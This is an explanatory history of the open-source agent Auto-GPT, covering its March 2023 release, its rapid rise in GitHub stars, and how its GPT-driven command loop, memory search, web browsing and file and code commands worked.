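# Auto-GPT: its release by Toran Bruce Richards in March 2023 and how it worked

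## The release of Auto-GPT and its rise on GitHub

Auto-GPT is an open-source Python program that Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Scotland, released in March 2023. A user gave it goals in plain English. The program repeatedly sent requests to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and carried out the step proposed in each answer, such as searching the web or saving a file. The project's page described it as an attempt "to make GPT-4 fully autonomous". Few open-source projects had drawn so much attention so quickly.

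A language model is a program trained to continue text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, could only produce text, so it needed another program to open a web page or save a file. Most people knew such models through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat website. Developers could also use them through an API, a paid interface through which a program sends text to the model and gets text back. OpenAI billed for this text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in one call. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a program has to resend the record of any earlier steps the model needs. An agent is a program that repeatedly has a language model choose an action and then gives it the result.

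Auto-GPT was an agent in this sense, and it contained no new model. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an essay from April 2023, emphasized that Auto-GPT took models anyone could already rent and called them in a loop, with prompts that helped them reason and pick tools. This partly explains how one developer could have it running within days of GPT-4's release.

### From Entrepreneur-GPT to Auto-GPT

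*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes Richards as the Edinburgh-based founder and lead developer of Significant Gravitas, a company that applies software techniques from video games to other uses. By his own account, Richards first wanted a program that would email him AI news every day. He then wanted one that could handle tasks needing long-term planning and change its approach as results came in, without a person typing each new instruction.

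Most accounts date Auto-GPT to 30 March 2023. Kahn writes that Richards uploaded it to GitHub that day, and Latent Space also dates the code's release to then. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share their work, and each project has its own repository, a folder of files with a history of every change. Auto-GPT's repository dates from 16 March, two weeks before the usual release date, according to Brevis Research's *AutoGPT* (2026), a machine-compiled timeline that takes the date from GitHub's own data. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* also dates the first version to 16 March and gives its original name as EntrepreneurGPT, which early project pages wrote as Entrepreneur-GPT.

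These dates are compatible. The code may have become public after the repository was created, because GitHub lets an owner keep a repository private and open it later. Richards' post of 30 March, which Know Your Meme reproduces, also suggests that the program changed around then. He called the video in it the "Latest Demo", so there had been earlier ones, and he told readers, "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!" Entrepreneur-GPT had come with a built-in task. Latent Space quotes the original demonstration, which described it as "an AI designed to autonomously develop and run businesses", with the sole aim of raising the user's net worth. The safest conclusion is that the project began on 16 March as an automated entrepreneur and that Richards presented the general-purpose program to the public on 30 March.

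### How word spread

The demonstration had only about 10,600 views after two weeks, according to Know Your Meme. On 1 April, Richards announced a "Massive Update" in a post that Gizmodo reproduces in full. He said Auto-GPT could now write Python scripts with GPT-4 and run them, which would allow it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". Brevis Research later counted 4.2 million views for this post and fewer than 40,000 for the demonstration.

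Auto-GPT could improve, at most, the comparatively simple code wrapped around GPT-4. The model itself ran on OpenAI's computers, and no script on a user's machine could alter it. Talk of self-improvement therefore overstated what the program could do, though it was understandable two and a half weeks after GPT-4's release.

On 2 April Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI's research team with a very large Twitter following, shared and commented on one of Richards' posts. Brevis Research identifies it as the code-execution announcement. In the comment, reproduced in the newsletter Everyday AI (2023), Karpathy called "AutoGPTs" the "next frontier of prompt engineering" (prompt engineering is the craft of wording requests to a model) and sketched a design. He wrote that one call to GPT is like one instruction on a computer, and that calls can be strung together into programs. The prompt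 would define the tools and the "cognitive loop". Information would move in and out of the context window much as a computer moves data between its disk and its smaller, faster working memory. The comment had more than 4,700 likes by 12 April, according to Know Your Meme.

Karpathy was more cautious in another post, which Latent Space quotes. He wrote that GPT models, unlike people, are unaware of their own strengths and limitations, including that their context window is finite and that they can "just barely do mental math". He added that an unlucky output can derail them. An agent that makes many model calls has many chances to fail this way.

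His plural, "AutoGPTs", also turned the product's name into a category. By mid-April, Kahn was using it that way and counted BabyAGI, a parallel project, among the AutoGPTs. Yohei Nakajima, a Seattle venture capitalist, released BabyAGI on 2 April after trying to automate running a start-up with GPT-4. Its first version kept a list of tasks for the model to work through but did not act on the internet itself. It had fewer than 150 lines of code, while Auto-GPT had grown to about 7,300 by the time Latent Space compared them.

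According to Brevis Research, a user other than Richards submitted the repository to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with software developers, about an hour before Karpathy's comment, and the thread collected 153 points. Two days later, Motherboard, Vice's technology section, published an article on the new agents. Know Your Meme quotes the article's claim that Auto-GPT made a language model into "an independent agent capable of carrying out actions and learning from its mistakes". Auto-GPT did not train the model, however, so a lesson from one step could affect a later step only if the program sent it back to the model as text.

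### The star counts

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it publicly, and each repository's page shows its star count. Auto-GPT is known largely for its star count, which writers often quote without a date. The date matters in April 2023 because the count could change by ten thousand overnight.

Two contemporary records make it possible to follow the rise. Changelog Nightly (2023), a daily newsletter on GitHub projects, listed the repositories that had gained the most stars that day. Tech Garden, a website that tracks popular repositories, published totals for the middle of the month. For the present day there is Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026), a page of statistics on the repository. The table sets Auto-GPT's totals beside those of the code behind Twitter's recommendations, which Twitter published on 31 March, a day after Richards' demonstration, according to the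 Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

| Date | Auto-GPT's stars | Average gain per day since the row above | Stars of Twitter's code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2023 | 2,104 | | 39,101 | Changelog Nightly |
| 6 April 2023 | 13,366 | 2,816 | 51,428 | Changelog Nightly |
| 10 April 2023 | 22,035 | 2,167 | 53,605 | Changelog Nightly |
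| 12 April 2023 | 35,559 | 6,762 | | Changelog Nightly |
| 13 April 2023 | 50,278 | 14,719 | | Changelog Nightly |
| 14 April 2023 | 59,090 | 8,812 | 54,747 | Tech Garden |
| 15 April 2023 | 67,717 | 8,627 | 54,892 | Tech Garden |
| 27 November 2026 | about 188,200 | 91 | | Trendshift |

Auto-GPT had 2,104 stars on 2 April, 1,509 of them added that day. Richards's earlier posts, including the code-execution announcement, had therefore brought in only about 600. The jump coincided with Karpathy's comment and the Hacker News thread, which came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

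The larger rise in stars came after those first days of April, which Brevis Research treats as the turning point. For the next eight days Auto-GPT gained a fairly steady two to three thousand stars a day, and then around 11 April the pace roughly tripled. Two thirds of the stars it had on 15 April arrived after the count of 10 April, more than a week after Karpathy's comment. No single event accounts for this increase. Auto-GPT was trending on Twitter by 12 April, with over 6,600 posts according to Know Your Meme, and the general press was starting to notice it, so by then new interest probably came mostly from the attention the project was already getting.

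Changelog Nightly's totals for 12 and 13 April differ by 14,719, but the newsletter gave the gain for 13 April as 11,969, presumably because its totals and daily gains covered slightly different hours. By either figure, 13 April had the largest daily gain in the series.

Timing also explains the difference between two star counts for 14 April. Brevis Research cites an archived copy of the repository's page, dated that day, with 49,200 stars, nearly 10,000 fewer than Tech Garden's total. The archived count is just below the 50,278 that Changelog Nightly reported for 13 April, a gap of about two hours at that week's pace. If the archive dated its copy by Universal Time and the newsletter closed its day in the American evening, the archived page comes from the first hours of 14 April and Tech Garden's total from much later that day.

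The date Auto-GPT reached 100,000 stars is less certain. At the pace of 14 to 15 April, it would have got there around 19 April. Vibe Agent Making's *AutoGPT Got 100K Stars and Then What?* (2026), a blog post and not a strong source, says only that it happened "a few weeks" after 12 April. Late April or early May covers both possibilities. Changelog Nightly's list for 23 April does not help narrow the date. It omits Auto-GPT, but that may be because the repository had by then moved from Richards' personal account to that of Significant Gravitas.

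### Which record did it hold?

The same blog post calls Auto-GPT, "by most accounts", the fastest-growing open-source project in GitHub's history. Many others have repeated the claim, usually without saying who measured it or over what period, so it is best treated as unverified.

Twitter's code is one reason to doubt the claim that Auto-GPT was the "fastest-growing" project on GitHub. Twitter's code had 39,101 stars by 2 April, its third day in public, while Auto-GPT gained 32,158 in the best three days of its series, from 12 to 15 April. Auto-GPT overtook Twitter's code between the counts of 13 and 14 April, because interest in the Twitter release had died away while interest in Auto-GPT was still growing. Twitter's code therefore grew faster over the first three days, but Auto-GPT grew faster over the first month. The claim depends on the period measured, which the people who repeat it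 seldom specify.

Latent Space reported that Auto-GPT had reached first place on GitHub's list of trending projects and was "far outpacing" every other open-source AI project. Daily figures from mid-April support this. On 12 April Auto-GPT gained 6,870 stars, while the runner-up in Changelog Nightly, Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a tool for training large models, gained 925. On 13 April Auto-GPT still gained more than three times as many stars as DeepSpeed. The gap had been much smaller on 6 April, when Auto-GPT gained 2,650 stars and JARVIS, another Microsoft project that connected language models to other AI systems, gained 2,035.

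Any claim Auto-GPT had to being GitHub's fastest-growing project has since passed to OpenClaw, an agent that works as a personal assistant on users' own devices. GitHub, which keeps the star counts, calls it "the fastest-growing project in GitHub history" in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025, and by 26 August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars, twice as many as Auto-GPT's repository has collected since March 2023. OpenClaw averaged at least 1,300 new stars a day over about nine months. Auto-GPT gained stars much faster than that in mid-April 2023 but did not keep up the pace.

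### What a star is worth

A user can star a project on GitHub with one click, without installing it. Installing Auto-GPT required some technical skill and a paid OpenAI account. The project's archived page of 14 April listed 49,200 stars and 687 watchers, users who had asked GitHub to notify them of activity in the project. That is about one watcher for every seventy stars, which gives a rough idea of how lightly people give stars. The page also listed 110 contributors, a large number for a program two weeks after its public demonstration and a better sign of serious interest than the stars.

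Some GitHub stars appear not to come from real users. Changelog Nightly's list for 23 April 2023 includes eight new repositories from two accounts, offering such things as social media bots, game modifications and a cryptocurrency miner. Each has exactly 78 stars, which would not happen if the stars reflected real interest. People also manipulate other marks of reputation. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that people had copied other contributors' proposed changes to build up a record of accepted work.

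None of this is evidence against Auto-GPT. The suspicious repositories had around a hundred stars at most, while Auto-GPT was gaining thousands a day. Its forks, the copies that users make to run or change the code themselves, also rose from 8,177 to 9,729 between 14 and 15 April. Automated accounts can create forks too, so this does not prove that every star was genuine. But real curiosity, driven by Karpathy, the press and millions of views, explains the figures well enough.

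The larger problem with today's total is that many of the stars are old. A repository keeps its stars when its contents change, and more than a third of the 188,200 were given by 15 April 2023, to a program that the project has since replaced. Trendshift recorded only 826 new stars in the 61 days to 27 November 2026, or about 14 a day. The repository has also fallen in GitHub's rankings as others have grown faster. OpenUK's undated profile, *Toran Bruce Richards*, listed it as 23rd with over 157,000 stars, and Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026) listed it as 40th on 1 November 2026 with some 30,000 more.

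In October 2023 Significant Gravitas raised $12 million. According to Brevis Research, the money came from the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures and from GitHub. The company has since turned the project, now spelled AutoGPT, into a platform for building and running agents with little programming.

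## The loop that had GPT-4 choose each next step

In Auto-GPT's loop, the model proposed each step and then received the result. Richards tried this out before he had a program that could run the loop, and a record of the attempt remains in the repository's history.

### The Entrepreneur-GTP log

In his prompt, Richards told the model, presumably GPT-4, that it was "Entrepreneur-GTP", a misspelling that runs through the early files. The prompt included the goal of raising Entrepreneur-GTP's net worth and listed twelve commands, such as searching Google, saving a note to long-term memory and registering an account on a website. The model had to answer in JSON, a text format of named fields that a program can read reliably. One saved change in the project's history, *Adds the 3rd message log file to the repository*, contains a session with sixteen replies from the model.

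The model's first command was a Google search for "simple and profitable online business ideas", which returned three results. Its next commands summarized the first result and saved a note to memory. The note referred to 18 business ideas but listed only the five from the summary.

Next, the model gave the command "Evaluate and select ideas". No such command existed, so the program replied that it was unknown. The model then responded with thoughts but no command. When asked again, it used a real command, "Start GTP-4 Instance", to open a second conversation with the model and have it pick the best idea. The answer was "Blogging with affiliate marketing", which means writing articles and earning a commission on the products they link to.

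Soon afterwards the model invented another command, "Develop and implement blogging with affiliate marketing strategy", which failed in the same way. Both names came word for word from the plan in the model's previous reply, so the model had apparently treated the next item in its plan as a command. An earlier draft of the prompt included a warning that nothing would happen unless the model used one of the available commands. Richards cut the warning when he shortened the prompt, and its absence may have made this mistake more likely.

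Several details suggest that a person, presumably Richards, was typing in the results. The search results contained no web addresses, so the model had to guess the address of the page to summarize, yet a suitable summary came back. Later the model tried to register the username "IndieEntrepreneurshipGPT" without naming a website, and the result described a Substack account called "Indiepreneur-GPT". A program would more likely have used the requested name or returned an error about the missing website.

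The session produced no article and no income. Six of GPT-4's sixteen replies saved notes to memory, and registering the account was the only step that would have changed anything outside the conversation. Still, GPT-4 had kept to the JSON format and found a way to continue after each unknown command, so it was reasonable to try automating the responses it received.

### The first main.py

Richards' first *main.py*, a Python file of about 250 lines, automated part of it. On each turn the program waited for the user to type something. It then combined the prompt, the contents of "permanent memory", the earlier messages and the user's new input, and sent them to GPT-4 through the API. It read the JSON in the reply and looked up the command by name. The function for that command returned text, which the program added to the message history on the next turn.

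The functions were stubs, placeholders that programmers write before the real code. The search function, for example, returned the text "Executing Google Search with term" followed by the search term, but did not search for anything. The model would have received a message implying that the search had worked, but no results.

The prompt listed the memory commands as "memory_add", "memory_del" and "memory_ovr", but the code recognized only "commit_memory", "delete_memory" and "overwrite_memory". A model that followed the prompt exactly would have received a message that the command was unknown. The program would also have crashed if the model replied without a command, as it had done twice in the log.

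Another mistake concerned the length of the history. The program had to leave out old messages once the text became too long for GPT-4's context window. To decide how many to keep, it started from a limit of 6,000 tokens and subtracted the length of the prompt in characters, the number of items in memory and a margin of 10. It then used the answer as a number of messages. With a prompt of roughly 2,500 characters and an empty memory, this gives:

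6,000 − 2,500 − 0 − 10 ≈ 3,500 messages

GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, which a few dozen messages could fill. The text would therefore have become too long before the limit removed anything.

The loop in this first version needed a person at every turn and had no working tools. Later versions kept its basic sequence of assembling the text, calling the model, reading the JSON, running the command and returning the result.

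### One turn of the April program

Abid, in *Duplicate from aliabid94/AutoGPT*, preserved a much fuller version that appears to date from April 2023. By then the user could choose the agent's name, its role and up to five goals. In outline, the program worked like this:

```
get the agent's name, role and goals from the user
system_prompt = name, role and goals
                + constraints, commands, resources, self-evaluation
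                + the required reply format
history = empty

repeat:
    text = system_prompt + date and time
           + related texts from memory
           + the most recent messages that fit
           + the fixed line asking for the next command
    reply = language_model(text)
    add the fixed line and the reply to history
    fields = repair and read the JSON in reply
    show the user the thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism
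    wait for approval, unless the user has switched this off
    result = run the command in fields
    save reply and result to memory
    add result to history
```

The loop ended when the user quit or the model chose the command "task_complete".

The program sent a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every call. Its constraints included "No user assistance" and a rule to use only the listed commands, which addressed the mistake in the Entrepreneur-GTP log. The list had twenty standard commands, from searching the web to sending a tweet, and a few more that depended on the user's settings. The resources were internet access, long-term memory, file output and helpers running on GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older and cheaper model. Under performance evaluation, the model was to review its actions, criticize its own "big-picture behavior", learn from past decisions and finish in as few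 steps as possible, since every command had a cost.

The fixed line, "Determine which next command to use, and respond using the format specified above", came at the end. According to a comment in the code, the memories and old messages between the system prompt and this line could distract the model from choosing a command, so the program repeated the request after them.

The space for those messages was small. In Abid's copy, the program allowed 4,000 tokens for each call and reserved 1,000 for the reply. The system prompt, date and memories could take up to 2,500 more, leaving as few as 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words, for the fixed line and all the recent messages. The prompt nevertheless listed the model's short-term memory limit as about 4,000 words, although even the full 4,000 tokens amount to only about 3,000 words.

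The program also had to handle replies that did not follow the format. It first passed each reply to a function named "fix_json_using_multiple_techniques". The name of the file containing this function suggests that a language model did some of the repairs. If the JSON was readable but had no command, the program reported the error to the model instead of crashing. It also accepted a few wrong command names that models tended to use, so "search" ran the Google command and "create_file" wrote a file. For any other invented name, it referred the model back to the list of available commands.

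The loop did not clear the old command at the start of a turn, so if the program failed to read the model's new reply, the previous command could come up again as if the model had just chosen it.

### Why the thoughts moved ahead of the command

The April reply format had two main parts. The first, "thoughts", contained the current thought, the reasoning, a short plan, some self-criticism and a summary to read aloud to the user. The second, "command", contained the command's name and its arguments, such as a search term. In the Entrepreneur-GTP log and the first *main.py*, the command came before the thoughts.

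The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. Reasoning written after the command can only explain or justify it, but if the thoughts come first, an objection in the "criticism" field can still lead to a different command.

Under the old order, the model responded to each new result with a command before it had written anything about that result, although the thoughts from its earlier replies were still in the history. In one example from the log, the model wrote "Evaluate and select ideas" as a command. It noted that no command existed for evaluating ideas only in its next reply, which contained no command. The reply after that had a valid command, but the error message surely helped too, so this one case cannot show how much difference the order made.

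Auto-GPT's loop combined reasoning and action in a way researchers had already studied. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues had a language model alternate between written thoughts and actions, such as looking up a page on Wikipedia, and returned the result of each action to the model as text. They found that the written thoughts generally improved results over acting alone. Auto-GPT added a much longer list of commands, files to write to and a goal the user chose.

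### Plans and sub-agents

Reports often said that Auto-GPT broke a large goal into smaller tasks, which is usually called task decomposition. It had no separate planner for this. On every turn, the model wrote a new plan as a short list in one field of its reply. The program showed the plan to the user but acted only on the command. It did not store the tasks as a list, check whether the next command matched the plan or mark anything as done. BabyAGI, by contrast, kept its task list in the program itself.

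The plan could still influence later steps because the whole reply went into the history, which the model could read on the next turn. But nothing prevented the model from dropping an item before completing it. In the Entrepreneur-GTP log, GPT-4 removed "Evaluate and select ideas" from the plan in the same reply in which it tried to use it as a command. The command failed, and the item never returned. After the second invented command, the plan consisted only of refining strategies that did not exist yet.

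In September 2023 a maintainer wrote on Auto-GPT's GitHub page that dividing the work into several prompts, for example to plan, execute and evaluate, greatly increased token use and mainly helped with complex tasks. A user replied by suggesting that the program keep splitting a plan until each step matched a built-in command and fitted into the context window, then give each step to a sub-agent.

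Auto-GPT already had sub-agents, each of which was just a separate conversation with GPT-3.5. To start one, the main model issued the command "start_agent" with a name, a short task description and a prompt. The program opened the conversation by instructing GPT-3.5 to reply "Acknowledged", then sent it the prompt. It returned the answer to the main loop as the command's result, and the main model could send the sub-agent more messages later. The program used the task description only as a label in its list of sub-agents and never sent it to the sub-agent.

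A sub-agent had no commands or loop of its own, so it could not search the web or save a file. It also received none of the main conversation, so the main model had to put everything the sub-agent needed into the prompt and could easily leave something out. In the Entrepreneur-GTP log, the model prompted its second instance to analyze the business ideas "in the long-term memory" but did not include them. Unless the person running the session pasted them in, the instance chose affiliate blogging without having those ideas.

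### How one mistake led to another

Every later step in the log depended on the choice of affiliate blogging. The model saved the choice to memory, requested a ten-step strategy, picked entrepreneurship as the blog's subject and registered an account. It never returned to the original ideas. The note in memory described affiliate blogging as the "chosen business idea" without indicating how doubtful the choice had been.

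The design made this kind of error likely to spread. The program added every reply and result to the history without checking whether it was true, and the model based its next step on that history. Within a few turns, the model could therefore be treating a wrong assumption as an established fact. If each step had a 95% chance of success and the model never corrected an error, a 20-step task would succeed only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

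In real runs, the model could recover from some errors. In the log, it recovered both times it received an unknown-command error. Other failures were harder to notice because they produced no error message, such as a search that returned irrelevant pages or a summary that left out thirteen of eighteen ideas. According to the maintainer's post on Auto-GPT's page, agents often carried on as if a failed action had worked, which could lead them to make things up. The maintainer recommended error messages clear enough for the agent to understand what had gone wrong.

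The "criticism" field offered only limited protection against mistakes. The model wrote it before the program ran the command, so it could not account for the result. The model could discuss the result on its next turn, but nothing required it to check whether the step had worked. In the log, the criticism mostly repeated general advice, such as keeping the business simple and legal, and in the last few replies it was "None".

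*Reflexion*, a paper that Noah Shinn and colleagues released in March 2023, describes a way to base a model's self-criticism on results. The model attempts a task and receives a signal of success or failure, for instance from a test of the code it has written. After a failure, it writes down what went wrong, and the program includes that note in the next attempt. Auto-GPT prompted GPT-4 to criticize itself in every reply but had no general test of success to base the criticism on. Such a test would have been hard to build for an open-ended goal such as increasing one's net worth.

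### GPT-4 or GPT-3.5?

GPT-4 did not always make the decisions in Auto-GPT, although the program was famous as a GPT-4 agent. The first *main.py* named GPT-4 directly in the code. The April program instead had settings for a "smart" model, by default GPT-4, and a "fast" model, by default GPT-3.5. The loop used the fast one. In Abid's copy, a programmer noted that the code "hardcodes the model to use GPT3.5" and should be changed. A separate copy of *chat.py*, the file that called the model, also selects the fast model.

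By default, this version had GPT-3.5 choose each next step. Users could change this by naming GPT-4 as the fast model or by starting the program in its GPT-4-only mode, but many may not have known they needed to. The project's bug report form added to the confusion with a warning that GPT-3.5's limitations might be to blame for problems in the GPT-3.5-only mode, although the main loop also ran on GPT-3.5 by default.

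The maintainer's post described GPT-4 as slower and more expensive, but better at complex tasks and at dealing with setbacks, both of which a long run involves. Early reviewers who saw the default April version go wrong and blamed GPT-4 were probably judging a weaker model.

GPT-3.5 was an understandable choice because it cost less and, in the spring of 2023, many developers were still waiting for API access to GPT-4. OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all paying API customers in July. Soon afterwards, Auto-GPT version 0.4.4 made GPT-4 the default smart model "once again", according to its release notes. The notes also described a clearer division of work, in which the smart model chose the commands and the fast one handled simpler jobs such as summaries.

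OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, the GPT-3.5 version Auto-GPT used, through its standard API. Its model retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, set the shutdown of both for 23 October 2026, and by November OpenAI had removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI had already shut down the original March 2023 release of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026. Anyone running the 2023 program today has to connect it to a different model, so a new test can't show how well the original combination worked.

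## Memory, web browsing, files and code

Auto-GPT could resend the full record of earlier steps with every call only during a short run, because the record soon outgrew the context window. Once an old instruction or search result no longer fitted, the model had no access to it. An early version of the project's GitHub README therefore listed both short-term and long-term memory among the program's features. Short-term memory was the recent messages in the prompt, and long-term memory was a store outside it.

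### Notes in every prompt

The first *main.py* kept long-term memory as a numbered list of notes. GPT-4 could add a note, or delete or overwrite an old one by giving its number. The program pasted the whole list into every prompt.

The drawback was that every prompt included the whole list, whether or not the notes were relevant to the current step. Fifty notes of 40 tokens each would take up 2,000 tokens, a quarter of GPT-4's standard context window. That left less room for the conversation, and the user paid for the same notes again with each call. The list also lacked anything the model had not saved.

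### Searching the memory by meaning

By April the program saved text to memory itself. After each turn, Abid's copy combined the model's reply, the command's result and any comment from the user into one text and stored it. It then put only the stored texts that seemed relevant into the next prompt.

To find them it used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. The AutoGPT project's code got its embeddings from an OpenAI model, text-embedding-ada-002, which turned any text into 1,536 numbers. Each turn then went as follows:

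1. The program took the last nine messages. Every turn added three (the fixed line asking for a command, the reply and the result), so nine messages covered three turns.
2. It sent them to the embedding model as a single text. The resulting embedding was the query.
3. It scored every stored text against the query and picked the ten with the highest scores.
4. It placed these after the system prompt and the date, introduced by the words "This reminds you of these events from your past".
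5. If the prompt so far exceeded 2,500 tokens, it dropped the lowest-scoring memory and counted again until the rest fitted.
6. It filled the remaining space with recent messages, newest first.

The score was a dot product. The program multiplied each number in the query *q* by the number in the same position in the memory *m*, and added up the results:

score = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + q₁₅₃₆m₁₅₃₆

The usual measure of similarity between two embedding vectors is cosine similarity, which divides their dot product by the product of their lengths. Auto-GPT could skip the division because OpenAI scales its embeddings to a length of 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity.

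Suppose a user wants a recommendation for running shoes, and embeddings have three numbers instead of 1,536. The recent messages are about comparing shoe prices and have the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Stored note | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Searched for the best running shoes" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 |
| "The user wants to spend no more than £60" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36 |

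The note about the search ranks first. With only two notes in the store, the model would receive both. After a longer run, with ten or more notes about shoes, the budget note would drop out of the top ten, although it is more useful for the task than another record of a search.

### The memory back ends

A memory back end stores the texts and their embeddings. The early README had set-up instructions for two, Redis and Pinecone. A later README from April listed five, and users could switch between them by changing one setting.

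| Back end | What the user had to set up | Memories at the next start |
|---|---|---|
| Local file (the default) | Nothing | Wiped |
| Redis | A database server, which could run on the same computer | Kept if the user turned off wiping |
| Pinecone | An account with an online database service | Wiped |
| Milvus | A separate database server | Wiped |
| Weaviate | A server or cloud account, or an experimental built-in version | Wiped |

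"Long-term" memory therefore usually lasted until the end of the run. The AutoGPT project's code wiped the local file because it opened the file in a mode that empties it before reading.

Users could also load their own documents into memory with a separate script. Because of the wiping, the README recommended running the script while Auto-GPT was running, and said the new memories would be available to the agent immediately. This could not have worked with the default back end, because Auto-GPT read the local file only at the start, then kept its own copy of the memories and overwrote the file whenever it saved another memory.

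### Why the agent repeated itself

The program searched its memory for text similar to the last three turns, and the closest matches were the stored records of those same turns. Abid's copy had no rule to leave them out, so much of the space for old memories could go to text that the model was about to see anyway among the recent messages. The developers evidently noticed the problem. AutoGPT's *Auto-GPT v0.3.0*, the release notes for a May 2023 version, lists a fix that added messages to memory only once the context window was full.

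The stored texts were also hard to tell apart. Every reply had the same JSON field names, and the program recorded one stock phrase as the user's feedback whenever the user approved a command by typing "y". The AutoGPT project's memory test used sentences that were far easier to distinguish, such as "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and "ChatGPT is an advanced AI model for conversation".

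Long results caused a worse problem. The program added recent messages from newest to oldest and stopped at the first one that did not fit. The newest was the result of the last command. If it was too long for the remaining space, which was sometimes only 500 tokens, the program sent no recent messages, not even the reply in which the model had chosen the command. Eight search results with descriptions could easily be too long.

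The model might still receive the result from long-term memory, where it was also stored, but long entries could fail to reach it this way too. When the agent browsed a website, the program stored the page in pieces of up to 8,192 characters, or about 2,000 tokens. A piece of that length could not fit under the 2,500-token limit alongside the system prompt. If it ranked first, the program would drop the nine memories below it and then the piece itself, leaving the model with no memories.

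An agent that can't see the result of a search may repeat it. Sometimes a command's result contained no useful information. For example, the command for sending a tweet displayed "Tweet sent successfully!" to the user but returned nothing to the loop, so the model's input showed only that the command had returned "None".

The developers tried to prevent repetition in the file commands by having the program log the files it had written and block a second write to the same name. AgentGPT, a similar agent that ran in a web browser, also had trouble with repetition, and its *v.0.7.0 beta* introduced a search over embeddings to filter out repetitive tasks.

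Version 0.3.0 of Auto-GPT added a running summary of earlier steps, which the program updated after each step. Unlike a search, a summary can keep a budget of £60 in the prompt even when the latest messages are about something else, provided the model includes it each time it rewrites the summary. The summary improved Auto-GPT's memory, but the program got no further than level 4 of a ten-level memory test introduced in the same release. According to Auto-GPT's notes, most of the remaining issues came from the memory system and from limitations in how the program generated its prompts.

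### Dropping the databases

In June 2023 the project removed most of the memory back ends. In its notes for version 0.4.0, it explained that work on the memory system had made Milvus, Pinecone and Weaviate incompatible. It described the removal of Redis as temporary and promised a new implementation as soon as possible. In later documentation, the project still listed all four as removed and called their return "subject to discussion".

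The project kept embeddings in a JSON file. According to its notes, version 0.4.3 added loading memories from that file, which suggests that the reworked program could previously save them but not read them back. AutoGPT's *Releases* shows that version 0.4.4 still had a module for this kind of memory.

Others later defended the decision on different grounds. BestHub's *Why AutoGPT Abandoned Vector Databases*, a reposted article and a weak source, cites a calculation by Han Xiao, the founder of the AI company Jina AI. If an agent takes 10 seconds to produce one memory, it needs about 11.6 days to produce 100,000. Databases such as Pinecone are built to search far larger collections quickly.

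The arithmetic supports the argument that Auto-GPT did not need a vector database. Comparing a query with 100,000 embeddings takes about 154 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. The April version's local file would have been slow at that size because the program rewrote the entire file after every addition, but a better file format could fix that. The argument does not show why the project dropped the databases, since the only reason given in its notes is compatibility. Keeping them would not have cured the forgetting either, because a faster database would still have returned the same ten memories.

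### Searching and browsing the web

These were the main commands for finding information and working with files and code:

| Command | What the model supplied | What it got back |
|---|---|---|
| google | A search phrase | Up to eight results |
| browse_website | A web address and a question | A summary and up to five links |
| read_file | A file name | The full text of the file |
| write_to_file, append_to_file | A file name and some text | A message of success or an error |
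| search_files | A folder | The names of the files in it |
| execute_python_file | The name of a Python file | Whatever the script printed |
| analyze_code | Code | Suggestions for improving it |
| improve_code | Code and suggestions | A new version of the code |
| write_tests | Code | Tests for it |

Despite its name, the "google" command searched DuckDuckGo unless the user had set up a Google API key. DuckDuckGo's results included titles and short descriptions. With a Google key, Abid's copy returned only links, so the model had to choose a page by its address alone. DuckDuckGo limited how often a program could search, and AutoGPT's *Auto-GPT v0.4.1* lists automatic retries among that version's improvements.

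To read a web page, Auto-GPT opened it in a browser, Chrome by default, and extracted the text. It split the text into pieces and used GPT-3.5 to answer the question the model had generated from each piece, or to summarize the piece if it did not contain the answer. GPT-3.5 then condensed the results into one answer. A single command to read a page of 40,000 characters would produce about five pieces and so need about six calls to GPT-3.5.

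The model in the main loop never received the page itself, so it could not detect when GPT-3.5 missed a detail or misread a table. The links were also of limited use, because the program returned the first five on the page, which on many websites belong to the menu at the top.

The April version had other commands, including ones for copying a GitHub repository and generating images. The image command could not work with its default settings in Abid's copy, because one function passed three values to another that accepted only two. Version 0.3.0 fixed this and introduced plugins, which let other developers add abilities such as reading a calendar or opening a garage door.

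### Files and the workspace

The file commands worked inside one folder, the workspace. By default the program rejected file names that pointed outside it, which protected the user's other files from a careless command. This protection had a gap because the browsing command in Abid's copy did not check addresses, and a browser can open local files as well as web pages. AutoGPT's notes for version 0.3.0 list a check on addresses before the web commands run.

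Reading a file returned all of its text, so a long file could push every recent message out of the next prompt. The rule against writing twice to the same filename applied even when the text was different. Deleting the file first did not help, because the log still contained the earlier write. The log stayed in the workspace after the program closed, so Auto-GPT still refused those writes in the next run. The model could add text to the end of a file, but to correct a sentence in the middle it had to save a new copy under another name. Version 0.4.3 added a command, "replace_in_file", that changed part of a file without loading all of it.

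### Running and writing code

Richards announced code execution on 1 April. In Abid's copy, the command ran a Python file from the workspace inside a Docker container. Docker runs programs in isolated environments, each with its own files, so a faulty script can do less damage to the rest of the computer. Auto-GPT started a container, waited for the script to finish and returned whatever the script had printed.

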